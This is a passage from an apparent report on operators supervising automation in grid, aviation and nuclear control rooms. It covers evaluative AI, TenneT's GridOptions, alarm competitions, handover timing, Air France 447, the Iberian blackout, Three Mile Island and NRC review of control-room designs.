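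They also argue that the experiment, with eight crews in each condition, may have been too small to detect a difference in how crews handled the failure. It didn't measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine and failure performance. Finally, they object that Jamieson and Skraaning gave little weight to the operators' own ratings, which fitted the lumberjack model. This last complaint is fair, but operators can feel out of the loop without performing badly, so the ratings can't settle the matter alone.

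In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each of their critics' points, accused the critics of one misrepresentation, and kept their conclusion. They still warn designers that evidence for the lumberjack model in complex work is lacking.

The nuclear experiment doesn't refute the lumberjack effect, because the automation never failed. But evidence from trained crews is still missing, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open for real work. The effect could be weaker in a control room than in a laboratory, since operators work in teams, train for years and learn when a system tends to go wrong. It could also be stronger, because laboratory participants use the automation for a few hours, while an operator may use it for ten years and lose skill as well as awareness.

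A newer laboratory at Halden should provide some of what is missing. It studies how operators cope when automatic systems work against each other or fail to indicate that they have reached their limits (Skraning, 2024, *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*). Operators there work alone, so the experiments will not show how much a crew helps.

### Designs that leave the operator something to do

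If choosing actions keeps operators informed, designers can try to leave that choice to them. In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke share Bainbridge's concern that people who follow advice stop thinking problems through. They argue that designers often automate a person's analysis when they only mean to support it.

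In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed an alternative called evaluative AI. The software offers several options with evidence for and against each, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. If a power line is overloaded, the software might show that one plan leaves the most spare capacity but needs six switching operations, while another needs only two but would leave the grid near its limit if a transformer failed. The operator has to weigh these plans and may know something missing from the software's data, such as that the crew at one substation has gone home.

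Choosing from a list of plans takes longer than approving a single recommendation, and a hurried operator can still pick the first one. Operators also no longer have to think of the options themselves, so they could lose the ability to devise a plan even if they can still compare plans.

AI4REALNET is an EU-funded project on AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic. Its paper *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways software can support an operator's thinking. The software can explain its advice, let the operator explore alternatives, require the operator to contribute, or show operators patterns in their own past decisions. A tool that requires a contribution might ask which line the operator expects to overload before it displays its own answer. The paper offers these as a framework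 for design, not as results.

Adaptive automation changes the degree of automation while the operator is working. A report from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists poor task performance and high workload as typical triggers, and describes the method as a promising remedy for complacency, lost awareness and fading manual skill. In the best-known evidence, a 1996 flight-simulation experiment, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy gave an automated monitoring task back to some participants for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, these participants noticed more of its failures than those who had never done the task by hand.

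That experiment supports returning work to operators at quiet times, but taking work away at busy times is riskier. If the software takes over switching when a storm raises the workload, the operator loses touch with the grid during the hours when they are most likely to have to take back control. Each change also adds another mode for the operator to keep track of. Letting operators decide when to hand over a task avoids some surprises, but gives them one more decision when they are already overloaded.

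With shared control, the person and the software take turns working on the same decision. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, designed three versions after listening to operators at the Dutch-German grid company TenneT think aloud. The researchers noticed that forecasts become more certain as an event approaches, but operators have less time to act on them.

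| When | What the operator does | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| The day before | Compares forecasts that disagree and looks for a plan that suits several | Tests each plan against the other forecasts |
| The same day | Fixes one part of a plan, then asks for help with what remains | Optimises again within those limits |
| During an outage | Names the affected region and sets a time limit | Searches quickly for a plan that restores safety |

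In all three designs, the operator steers the search as well as judging its result, so operators should keep using more of their planning skill. Koster and colleagues published the designs in April 2026 with a sketch of the screens, and present them as a first step.

### GridOptions

TenneT already has a simpler tool in its control room. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes the first version, which covers part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid where demand to connect solar parks is high. Operators can relieve an overloaded line there by changing how lines join at nine substations, which reroutes power. This costs far less than paying power stations to change their output, but there are too many combinations to check by hand.

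The tool runs in the evening, when operators examine the plan for the next day, and may take about an hour. It first calculates the flows for every permitted combination, including the flows if a line or another part failed. It keeps the combinations that stay safe for the longest and links them into schedules for the whole day. Some schedules keep the lines lightly loaded, while others need less switching. The tool groups similar schedules, picks 20 to 30 that represent different compromises, and checks them with the simulator TenneT uses for normal operations. The operator compares them in a table and chooses one.

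TenneT calls this AI, but the plans come from search and optimisation, not from a model trained on data.

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with all eight of the tool's users, who are senior operators. Each went through 11 small steps in the control room while a researcher noted whether they needed help. All eight finished. Four made no mistakes, two asked a question near the end about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. Three later did broader tasks and filled in questionnaires on workload and usability.

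| Measure (scale of 0 to 100) | Average score | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the guided steps | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69 | 8 |
| Usability | 92 | 3 |
| Workload | 0 | 3 |

The success score shows that operators can navigate the tool, but it doesn't measure whether they choose better plans with it. The researchers picked two of the three operators for their excellent results in the guided steps, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the later scores. This selection makes the high usability rating less surprising. The workload score of zero probably reflects a calm session with a few easy tasks, and Viebahn and colleagues accept that a more stressful situation might produce a different score. Several of the researchers, including Viebahn, work for TenneT.

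The three operators worked in almost exactly the order the designers had expected. Sometimes they skipped the drawing that shows which switches to operate, because they already knew from years of planning without the tool. A newcomer who starts with the tool may not learn this.

Viebahn and colleagues write that offering several options reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance, but their evaluation could not test this. The tool never gave poor advice, so we don't know whether the operators would have noticed a bad plan or shown automation bias. The researchers identify this as something for later tests. One fairly easy test could be to keep a line in the grid model while it is out for maintenance and see which operators notice.

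### TenneT's choice and Swissgrid's

Swissgrid's Autopilot activates reserves without an operator's approval, while TenneT's operators make every decision and give the switching instructions by telephone. Both choices may be sensible, because the two jobs allow different amounts of time for a decision. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, use the idea of a last time to decide, which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If a line will disconnect in 15 minutes and a power station needs ten to change its output, the operator has five minutes to decide. TenneT's operators compare plans the evening before and usually have hours, while Swissgrid's operators had much less time.

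Mistakes also have different consequences. A wrong order for reserve probably costs money in most cases, and a later order can correct it. A wrong switching plan could overload a line, so there is a stronger reason to have someone examine the plan first.

The two companies' published results can't be compared directly. Swissgrid has reported forecast errors and costs, but not how well its operators perform when the Autopilot is wrong. TenneT has reported how easily operators use its tool and says the tool's plans relieve the grid better than the operators' own, but Viebahn and colleagues did not measure the tool's effect on operators' decisions. If the lumberjack effect holds in control rooms, Swissgrid should get better routine results than TenneT and have more trouble after a failure. Most of the evidence for that prediction comes from studies of students, and neither company has published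 a test of it.

The value of an advisory tool also depends on whether operators use it, and Swissgrid's operators mostly did not use theirs. Viebahn and colleagues did not report how often TenneT's operators adopt a plan from GridOptions on an ordinary evening. If they seldom do, they will stay practised at planning, but TenneT will benefit little from the tool.

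## When a learned controller hands back control

TenneT's operators never have to take over from GridOptions, because it never has control, but Swissgrid's operators may have to take over from the Autopilot on any shift. This handover can go wrong if nobody notices that conditions have left the controller's operating envelope, or if the operator has too little time to work out what is happening.

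### Written limits and learned ones

Engineers document the operating limits of most equipment, such as a pump's maximum speed or a pipe's maximum pressure, so anyone can compare a reading with the limit and see how much room is left.

Written limits can still be badly chosen. Most European companies keep their 400-kilovolt (kV) grids between 380 and 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV at times, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Some Spanish power stations only had to stay connected up to 435 kV, which left no margin between the highest permitted voltage and the level at which they could disconnect.

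A learned controller's operating envelope depends on its training data, and nobody has documented it. Its makers can list the highest and lowest value of each input in training, but they can't list every missing combination of inputs or tell how far outside the data the controller will still work. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) adds that standard reinforcement learning maximizes expected reward and gives no hard guarantee against a catastrophic action, especially in rare disturbances. A controller that does slightly better on 999 ordinary days may therefore score higher than one that avoids a disaster on the thousandth.

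Researchers can test the operating limits of a trained controller by freezing it and making its task harder. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) describes such a test on a simulated grid with 22 generators, where demand is more uncertain than it was in training. The test changes only the uncertainty in demand, but a real grid also gets new solar parks, rebuilt lines and new price rules.

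### In time, too late or not at all

Suppose a learned controller manages the voltage on a grid with many solar parks, and a cloudless public holiday brings more sun and less demand than any day in its training data. If the controller reports at 11:00 that the forecast for noon is outside its operating range, the operator has an hour to prepare. If it reports this only at 11:58, the voltage may already be climbing. It may also report nothing and keep switching equipment as it would on an ordinary sunny day, until a power station disconnects and the operator has to work out what is wrong before starting to fix it.

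Automatic correction makes a fault more likely to go unnoticed because it hides the symptoms, as the autopilot did on the Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine. Suppose a controller keeps a pipeline's pressure on target by adjusting the pumps. The pumps normally run at 85% of capacity, and a growing leak requires another five percentage points every hour. The pressure stays on target for three hours, until the pumps reach 100%. It then starts to fall because the pumps have no capacity left, although the leak is growing no faster. An operator raising the pump speed by hand would probably have wondered why it had to keep increasing.

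The pump speed showed the problem all along, so operators need to see how much correction the controller has left as well as the result of its corrections. In this example, an alarm set to sound when half the spare capacity was gone would have given them an hour and a half to respond. Such an alarm is harder to design for a learned controller that makes small adjustments to dozens of devices, because no single device shows how much total capacity has been used.

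### How software can detect the limit

The simplest check compares each input with its range in the training data. It would catch record sunshine, but it could miss ordinary sunshine combined with unusually low demand and a line out for maintenance. It also misses changes in how the world responds to the same inputs. After Switzerland's price rule took effect in January 2026, the Autopilot's inputs could have looked normal while trading firms reacted to them differently.

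Another method is to estimate the controller's uncertainty. Engineers can train several versions and treat disagreement between them as a sign that conditions are unfamiliar. But all the versions learned from the same data, so they may agree on a wrong answer. The company also has to decide whether to display a confidence level beside every action or to alert the operator when confidence is low. A displayed level helps only if someone looks at it.

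A third approach is to simulate the next half hour and see whether the controller's plan keeps the grid within its limits. This depends on how accurately the simulator models the grid. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, describes how inaccurate models of solar and wind equipment left Brazil's grid operators unaware of certain risks in 2023. One line tripped, others followed, and about 30 million people lost power.

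A company can also compare the controller's forecasts with what happened. Swissgrid can do this soon after each forecast, without relying on the Autopilot to detect its own limits. However, Swissgrid can find a forecast error this way only after the Autopilot has acted on it.

### A competition in warning before failure

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition that tested whether software could warn an operator that it was about to fail. The competition attracted 100 participants, whose programs, called agents, ran a simulated grid through 24 separate weeks in five-minute steps while an opponent program disconnected a line about once a day. A run ended in failure if any demand went unmet. Agents could reroute power, change the output of power stations, or send an alarm that named one of three regions as the source of trouble.

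The "operator" was a number called the attention budget. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget recovered by 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of three. An agent that sent too many alarms could therefore have no units left when it needed one.

Grid operating costs made up 70% of the score and alarms the other 30%. An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before failure. Marot and colleagues judged that a later alarm would leave no time to study the problem and an earlier one would be too vague.

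| Outcome of a run | Alarm score |
|---|---|
| No failure | 100 |
| Alarm 35 minutes before failure, right region | 100 |
| Alarm 35 minutes before failure, wrong region | 67 |
| Alarm nearer either end of the window | Lower, down to 0 |
| Failure without a valid alarm | −200 |

The two best agents each survived 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid alarm in five of its eight failures, and the runner-up in four of its eight. In six of the seven failures without a valid alarm, the best-timed alarm came only ten minutes before the failure. In the seventh, the runner-up's best-timed alarm came 75 minutes before the failure. The runner-up then ran out of budget and made a long series of changes that took the grid far from its usual layout.

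The published scores imply that only one of the nine valid alarms named the right region, although the numbers are too small to conclude much. False alarms were also common. The winner sent about 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 across all its runs, which included eight failures. Some of the false alarms probably came before problems that the agent then solved, but a real operator would still have had to investigate those alarms.

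Marot and colleagues also tested simple alarm rules on two agents of their own, one that never acted and one that used simulation to find corrective actions. The table shows how many of 24 month-long runs produced a successful alarm.

| Alarm rule | Passive agent | Active agent |
|---|---|---|
| A line is out and another is overloaded | 14 | 10 |
| Also simulates the loss of vulnerable lines | 21 | 13 |

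The passive agent's failures were easier to predict because an uncorrected overload usually leads to failure. The active agent solved many of the easy problems, so the alarm rule raised unnecessary alarms for those and missed the complicated failures that remained. The rule was left with the hard cases, as Bainbridge's operators were, so a better controller may also need a better warning system.

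Marot and colleagues suggested learning the alarm itself from data. The winners' work is hard to build on, though, because *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, reports no known papers by any of them.

Some newer designs restrict the controller instead of training it to warn. The 2026 paper on safety shielding puts the learned controller inside a separate layer of safety checks that operates while the grid is running. The shield can stop an action that would break a known limit, but it cannot guarantee that a good action is available. A series of actions that each pass the check may also leave the grid with no safe next action.

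*A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) describes a module that imitates a human operator. During training, the module corrects the controller's actions whenever it predicts a voltage violation. This should train the controller to act more safely, but the "human" is again a program, and the corrections cover only situations that arise in training.

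In *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026), the learned agent acts only when the load on a line passes a specified threshold, so it is clear when the agent is in charge. This reverses the division of work that worried Bainbridge, because the agent handles the difficult moments. If it fails, though, the operator takes over a grid already under strain.

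### The handover time budget

A warning is early enough only if:

time available > time to notice + time to understand + time to act

Suppose a controller hands back control 12 minutes before a line will disconnect. The operator needs 2 minutes to notice the alarm, 15 to understand the state of the grid and 3 to carry out a remedy. That takes 20 minutes in total, so the remedy comes 8 minutes too late.

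A louder alarm and a faster switching command would not fix this. Even if noticing and acting took no time, the operator would still need 15 minutes to understand the situation and have only 12. The company would have to get the warning more than 8 minutes earlier, help the operator understand the situation in less than 7 minutes, or delay the failure. Fifteen minutes is not a pessimistic figure, since Bainbridge's plant operators allowed themselves at least that long before a shift.

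In practice, the operator would probably act before fully understanding the grid's state. To leave three minutes for the remedy, they would have to choose one nine minutes after the alarm, when they had studied the grid for only seven. They would be partly guessing, and a wrong guess could shorten the time left.

By this standard, an alarm 35 minutes before failure, the competition's ideal, leaves 15 minutes to spare. An alarm 15 minutes before failure still earns points but comes too late to be useful. Six of the nine valid alarms came more than 20 minutes before failure. Operators also vary, and if one in ten needs 25 minutes to understand the situation, a company that wants nearly all of them to succeed has to plan for 30 minutes instead of 20.

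### Air France 447: a handover without warning

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigator, the airspeed readings became inconsistent at 2:10:05, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier, so two co-pilots had to take over. When he returned, a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft had already stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the sea at 2:14:28.

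The automation detected that its speed data were unreliable and stopped using them, which was better than continuing with bad data, but it gave no advance warning. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilot flying made large, abrupt control movements and raised the nose by up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. Investigators attributed the excessive inputs to startle and emotional shock.

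The crew had four minutes and 23 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the impact, but they spent most of it in a stall they never diagnosed. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the aircraft left its flight envelope less than a minute after the disconnection. BEA found that the pilots' inputs had destabilised the flight path, so their own actions partly determined how much time they had. They would have had longer if they had kept the aircraft steady while they worked out which readings to trust. An operator who starts switching lines before understanding a fault can likewise make a slow problem escalate quickly.

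According to AVweb, neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or with doubtful speed readings, which suggests a gap in training more than skill decay. The captain's return didn't help much, because he had less than three minutes left and had missed the events that explained the situation. A supervisor called to a control room in the middle of a failed handover would face the same difficulty.

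### The Iberian blackout: when manual control was too slow

The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut power to mainland Spain and Portugal, and none of its identified causes involved AI. It shows how much grid operators can do by hand and how quickly manual control can become inadequate. The latest findings are in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the association of European grid companies on the investigation it set up.

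The problem was high voltage. Lightly loaded power lines tend to raise the voltage, and operators can lower it with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. In Spain, operators connected and disconnected these reactors by hand. In the half hour before the blackout, there were two episodes in which power swung back and forth across the grid. Operators reduced exports and reconnected lines, which calmed the swings but raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some reactors because the voltage dipped during the swings.

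| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts rising at many points; about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity is connected |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, cutting off 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants producing another 1,655 MW disconnect |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:27 | The blackout is complete |

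Each power station that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage further and made the next disconnection more likely. The blackout came 30 seconds after the Granada transformer disconnected. ENTSO-E concluded that manual switching was too slow for operators to connect the remaining reactors in time.

By EPRI's count, operators took more than 100 manual switching actions that affected the voltage that morning, and connecting reactors helped to stabilise the voltage until 12:32. In one ten-minute period they disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and twice changed a voltage setting on a direct-current link. Contingency analysis typically runs every 5 to 15 minutes, so when operators switch equipment this quickly, its results can be out of date before they read them. EPRI doesn't know which tools the Spanish control room had or how they performed.

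Other remedies had to start much earlier to work in time. Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025) reports that the fastest available thermal power station needed about 90 minutes to warm up. To help by 12:32, it had to start at around 11:00, but it started only minutes before the collapse. Portugal's grid company had agreed to receive less power from Spain, starting at 12:45 at the earliest.

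Operators had reasons to act by 11:00. The voltage had been varying noticeably since 10:30, and on 22 April it had jumped by about 20 kV in less than two minutes in the south-west. Cambridge Judge Business School (2026) concludes, in a set of slides, that the rise in voltage was not unexpected. EPRI asks why operators didn't bring fast-starting hydroelectric plants online, and the public reports do not explain why. EPRI's funders both run power stations in Spain, where the investigators found that several conventional generators had absorbed too little reactive power. The funders therefore have an interest in drawing attention to the control room.

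The expert panel recommended switching the reactors automatically. This follows Bainbridge's rule for failures that develop within seconds, and it doesn't require AI. Automatic switching would also mask problems, because the voltage could look normal until the last reactor was in use. According to pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026), operators on the day of the blackout had no live view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators supplied. They would need that view even more if the reactors switched automatically.

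### Falling back to a simpler controller

If an operator needs 20 minutes to take over and the failure leaves only 12, a simpler controller could run the process in the meantime. It might follow a few written rules, such as keeping the pumps at a safe speed or holding power stations at their last settings. It would probably perform worse than the learned controller, but engineers could state its limits and the operator could predict what it would do.

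The fallback has to work from whatever state the learned controller leaves. A learned controller might load a line to 95% because it can reroute power within a minute. If the fallback can only adjust power stations' output, which takes ten minutes, it may be too slow to protect that line. The company would then have to keep the learned controller within conditions the fallback can handle, and give up some of the savings.

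A fallback also works only within a limited range of conditions. Spain and Portugal had automatic schemes that disconnect customers when the frequency falls. On 28 April these schemes worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because their designers had prepared for a shortage of generation, not a rapid rise in voltage. According to EPRI, disconnecting customers can make high voltage worse.

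The fallback should take over when the learned controller reports that it has reached its limits, but also when independent measurements show a problem, such as a voltage outside its written range, because the learned controller may fail silently. The two controllers should share as little as possible. In 2003, FirstEnergy's backup computer took over the alarm program in its stalled state, and a fallback that reads the same faulty sensor as the main controller could fail with it. Once the fallback takes over, it should keep running until an operator switches back, and a display should clearly show which controller is running to avoid mode confusion.

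Swissgrid's task is relatively forgiving because, if the Autopilot stopped ordering the cheaper reserves, automatic reserve would presumably cover much of the imbalance at a higher price while the operators caught up. Swissgrid could switch the Autopilot off for an hour on a calm day and measure how long its operators take to place their first sensible order.

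## Lessons from digital control rooms in nuclear plants

A US nuclear power company must usually show the regulator that its crews can handle an emergency before it makes a major change to a control room, whereas Swissgrid can choose whether to test how its operators take over from the Autopilot. The US requirement grew out of an accident in 1979. Because of it, nuclear power probably has the most thorough record of how operators perform when a company rebuilds their control room.

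### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure but then stuck open, letting cooling water escape for more than two hours. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the panel had gone out, but the light only showed whether the control system was signaling the valve to open, not whether it was open.

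The falling pressure pointed to a leak, but the water level was rising in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the pressure. The operators had been trained never to let it fill up, so they cut back the emergency cooling, which had started automatically, and about half of the reactor core melted. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. Alarms had meant little even on ordinary days. A shift supervisor later testified that at least 52 were always lit.

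Some investigators blamed the accident at Three Mile Island on operator error. The presidential commission under John Kemeny agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but wrote in its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* that operator error did not explain the fundamental causes. An NRC analysis from December 1979 also suggested that the plant's design, the operators' training and the emergency procedures had shaped what the operators did. *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 1980) examined the control room itself for the regulator's inquiry.

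The NRC then made companies review their control rooms, and required new designs to reflect current knowledge of human factors. Companies also rewrote their emergency procedures. The old ones had told operators what to do about a particular accident, so operators had to identify the accident first. The new ones start from symptoms, such as low pressure, and tell operators how to keep the core cool even if they don't know the cause. Enbridge's ten-minute rule didn't require a diagnosis either, until its staff made the limit depend on one.

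### From panels to screens

In a conventional nuclear control room, gauges, switches and alarm tiles cover the walls. Each has a fixed place, so an experienced operator can scan a panel and notice a reading that looks wrong.

When companies modernise a control room, they replace the panels with desks and screens. They often add computerised procedures, which show each step next to the live readings it depends on. Some can also carry out a sequence of steps, such as opening several valves in order, once an operator starts it.

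Most US nuclear companies have modernised only part of the control room. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Safety Related Instrumentation Control Pilot Upgrade* (2024), regulatory barriers largely prevented them from replacing the most important safety systems until the NRC streamlined its approval process. Many operators therefore work in hybrid control rooms, with new screens for some equipment and old panels for the rest.

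### Finding the right page

A digital control room can have thousands of display pages. One system that NRC researchers studied had more than 1,100, so an operator with eight screens would see less than 1% of them at once. Researchers call this the keyhole effect. Operators have to find pages, arrange windows and remember what they saw on the last page, which takes attention away from the plant.

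NRC's *The Effects of Interface Management Tasks on Crew Performance and Safety*, published in 2002, drew on interviews with experts from several industries, scenario walkthroughs at seven process-control sites and two simulator studies. It found that operators sometimes paid so much attention to the screens that they monitored and controlled the process less well. When they were very busy, though, they often stopped searching for other pages and relied on whatever page was already open.

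Operators avoided searching even at quiet times, because they did not know where to look or had never learned to set up a display. Many chose a set of pages and never changed it, which turned a flexible system back into something like a fixed panel. In hybrid rooms, operators often returned to the old panels when a situation became difficult, a fallback they lose if the company removes the last of those panels.

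Part of the problem was that designers usually gave each plant system its own pages. A routine task can involve several systems, so an operator may have to switch back and forth between the same few pages. The researchers recommended pages that bring together everything a task requires. They also wanted designers to work out what operators need to see at the same time before deciding how many screens to buy.

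It is unclear how much these problems affect safety. In a screening exercise, a team of specialists judged that a hypothetical upgrade with these features was likely to be "potentially safety significant". But one "likely" among seven answers was enough for that verdict, and the researchers had found very few studies of the subject in complex workplaces. Risk analysts have a similar difficulty. Ulrich and Boring (2018) point out in *Expanding GOMS-HRA from Analog to Digital Human-Machine Interfaces* that most methods for estimating operators' error rates date from analogue panels, where operators did not have to find a control on a screen before using it.

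Better displays can help with some tasks. Most screens show the plant as a diagram of pipes and pumps. Researchers at Halden tested "ecological" displays, which show physical relationships, such as whether as much water is entering a tank as leaving it. Operators were better at monitoring for unanticipated events with the ecological displays, but on other tasks they did about as well with either kind.

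### Computerised procedures and the crew

Computerised procedures can reduce errors. In a 1995 study by Sharolyn Converse, eight two-person teams of licensed operators ran a small-scale model of a reactor plant with paper procedures and with a computerised system from Halden. In simulated accidents, they made about half as many errors with the computerised system, although they started the procedure faster on paper. In normal operation, she found no difference in speed or errors.

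NRC researchers later studied a conventional control room that a company had fitted with computerised procedures, a new alarm system and graphic displays. They observed crews during simulated disturbances and interviewed operators. The crews liked the new equipment and had a lower workload, but it also changed how they worked together.

With paper procedures, the supervisor reads a step aloud, an operator finds the reading on the panel and calls it back, and everyone hears the exchange. A computerised procedure can show the supervisor the reading directly, so the supervisor can work faster and almost alone. The operators are then free to watch the rest of the plant, but they may lose track of which step the supervisor has reached, and they have fewer chances to say that a reading looks wrong.

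A computerised procedure can be misleading, for example because a sensor has failed. Figures on how often nuclear crews follow such a procedure despite contrary evidence are hard to find, but an aviation experiment tested a similar situation. In 1992 Kathleen Mosier and two colleagues gave airline crews a simulated engine fire. An electronic checklist called for shutting down one engine, although the instruments showed worse damage to the other. Three-quarters of the crews with the most automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with a quarter of those with a paper one. The experiment was small, and a nuclear crew has more people and often more time, so the percentages may be quite different in a control room.

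Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment with licensed crews was more encouraging about computerised procedures, but their procedure system never failed.

### How the regulator reviews a control room

NRC staff review control-room designs using a guide called NUREG-0711, *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*. Its third revision (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012) has 12 elements, which cover a project from planning to years after start-up. The table shows how the main elements apply to a relief valve that sticks open.

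| Element | What the company might do |
|---|---|
| Operating experience | Study earlier cases, such as Three Mile Island |
| Division of work | Decide whether a machine or an operator closes the backup valve |
| Task analysis | List the readings, controls and time the operator needs |
| Staffing | Check that someone will be free to do it |
| Screens, procedures and training | Show the valve's measured position and teach the response |
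| Validation | Have full crews handle the failure on a simulator |
| Later monitoring | Check that crews still perform well after several years |

Task analysis could have exposed the problem with the valve light at Three Mile Island. An operator who has to stop a leak needs to know whether the valve is closed, but the light showed only the command sent to the valve.

In validation, the company tests the people and the finished design together. Crews run a realistic simulator through normal operation, accidents and equipment failures, and the company compares their performance with criteria it set beforehand. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) explains how reviewers should judge such a test. The results are useful only if the simulator, the crews and the scenarios resemble those in the real plant. The scenarios should include screen failures. NRC guidance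 has covered the effects of faulty digital equipment on operators since 2020.

Even a perfect result can leave a lot of doubt, because a plant typically has only five or six crews for each reactor. Suppose a share q of all crews would fail a certain scenario. The chance that six randomly chosen crews all pass is:

(1 − q)⁶

If the failure rate were 39%, there would still be about a 5% chance that all six crews passed. Six passes out of six therefore rule out only failure rates above 39%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out failure rates above 5%, 59 crews would have to pass without a failure. Reviewers can learn more from how quickly each crew acted and how much margin it had left than from a count of passes.

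Crews go through validation soon after training and know that something is about to go wrong, so it can't show how they will respond at 4 a.m. after months without a fault, or how much skill they will have lost in ten years. It can also test only the failures that someone thought of. Changes are expensive once the design is complete, so some designers also test early versions with operators.

### Limerick

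In January, the NRC (2026) approved a major upgrade at Limerick, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania. Limerick will be the first operating US plant to replace several analogue safety systems with a single digital one, and its control room will get new controls and displays. The owner, Constellation (2026), puts the cost at $167 million and expects better reliability and fault diagnosis. Nuclear Engineering International's *Limerick digital modernisation approved* adds that the new equipment will allow more automation.

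The reactors date from 1986 and 1990, and their licences run until 2044 and 2049. For years, operators who learned on the old panels will probably work beside colleagues who have only used the screens. Constellation could compare the two groups in its simulator, particularly in scenarios where the screens fail. The regulator's announcement includes no figures on how crews performed with the new design.

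### Reactors that need fewer operators

US rules normally require at least four licensed operators on shift for one operating reactor. New designs need fewer. In 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted a minimum of three for a control room for up to 12 small NuScale reactors.

The NRC has since gone further with *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), a proposed rule published in May. It would apply to reactors with no more than 10 tonnes of nuclear fuel material and a dose limit of 1 rem (10 millisieverts) to the public in an accident. Power Magazine's *NRC Unveils Part 57* reports that an NRC official compared their risk with that of today's research reactors.

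How closely the regulator would supervise the operators depends on whether the reactor needs them to stay within that dose limit. Dickson, Balazik and Kennedy (2026), in *Proposed 10 CFR Part 57*, summarise the difference:

| | Safe without operator action | Operator action needed |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | A general one; the company reports its operators' names each year | The NRC licenses each person |
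| Examination | The company runs its own, under a programme the NRC has approved | The NRC approves the examination and decides on each licence |
| Medical examination | Not required | Required |

For reactors in the first column, companies would not have to provide a full plant simulator. The proposal also allows autonomous or remote operation, according to an NRC summary. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026) notes that the NRC asked for comments on both. A presidential order requires a final rule by 23 November 2026.

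Cooling a reactor by natural processes after an accident is a serious answer to Bainbridge, because the public then doesn't depend on an operator who may be out of practice. The NRC recognises that "very long periods" may pass before anyone has to adjust the reactor by hand, and it would require companies to maintain their operators' proficiency and restore it when necessary.

But the proposal still leaves operators with their hardest task, because they could depart from the licence conditions in an emergency. The NRC allows this because it accepts that it can't predict every scenario. The people with this authority would have had less practice and less independent testing than today's operators. They would rarely need to use it if the safety analysis is right, so the quality of the NRC's review matters a great deal. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants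 to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that an NRC commissioner told Congress in May that the agency was losing its most experienced staff.

### Using the nuclear record on grids and pipelines

Operators can shut down a reactor within seconds, but the danger continues because the fuel keeps producing heat. At Three Mile Island, this heat melted the core after the reactor had shut down. Oil can likewise keep draining from a broken pipeline after the pumps stop. A grid company can't shut down its grid without cutting off its customers, so the reasoning behind the microreactor proposal applies poorly to grids.

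Nuclear crews are also larger than most control-room teams elsewhere, and they practise on simulators throughout the year. A pipeline operator may sit alone at a console, with no colleague to question what a computerised procedure recommends. The nuclear results could make such procedures look safer than they would be for a lone operator. However, any loss of crew communication would not affect someone who already works alone.

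Nuclear automation mostly follows written rules, so a validation can hold for years. A learned controller may behave differently each time engineers retrain it, so an earlier validation may no longer apply. A grid company could keep a small set of standard scenarios and run them with operators after every retraining. In some of them, the controller should fail without warning.

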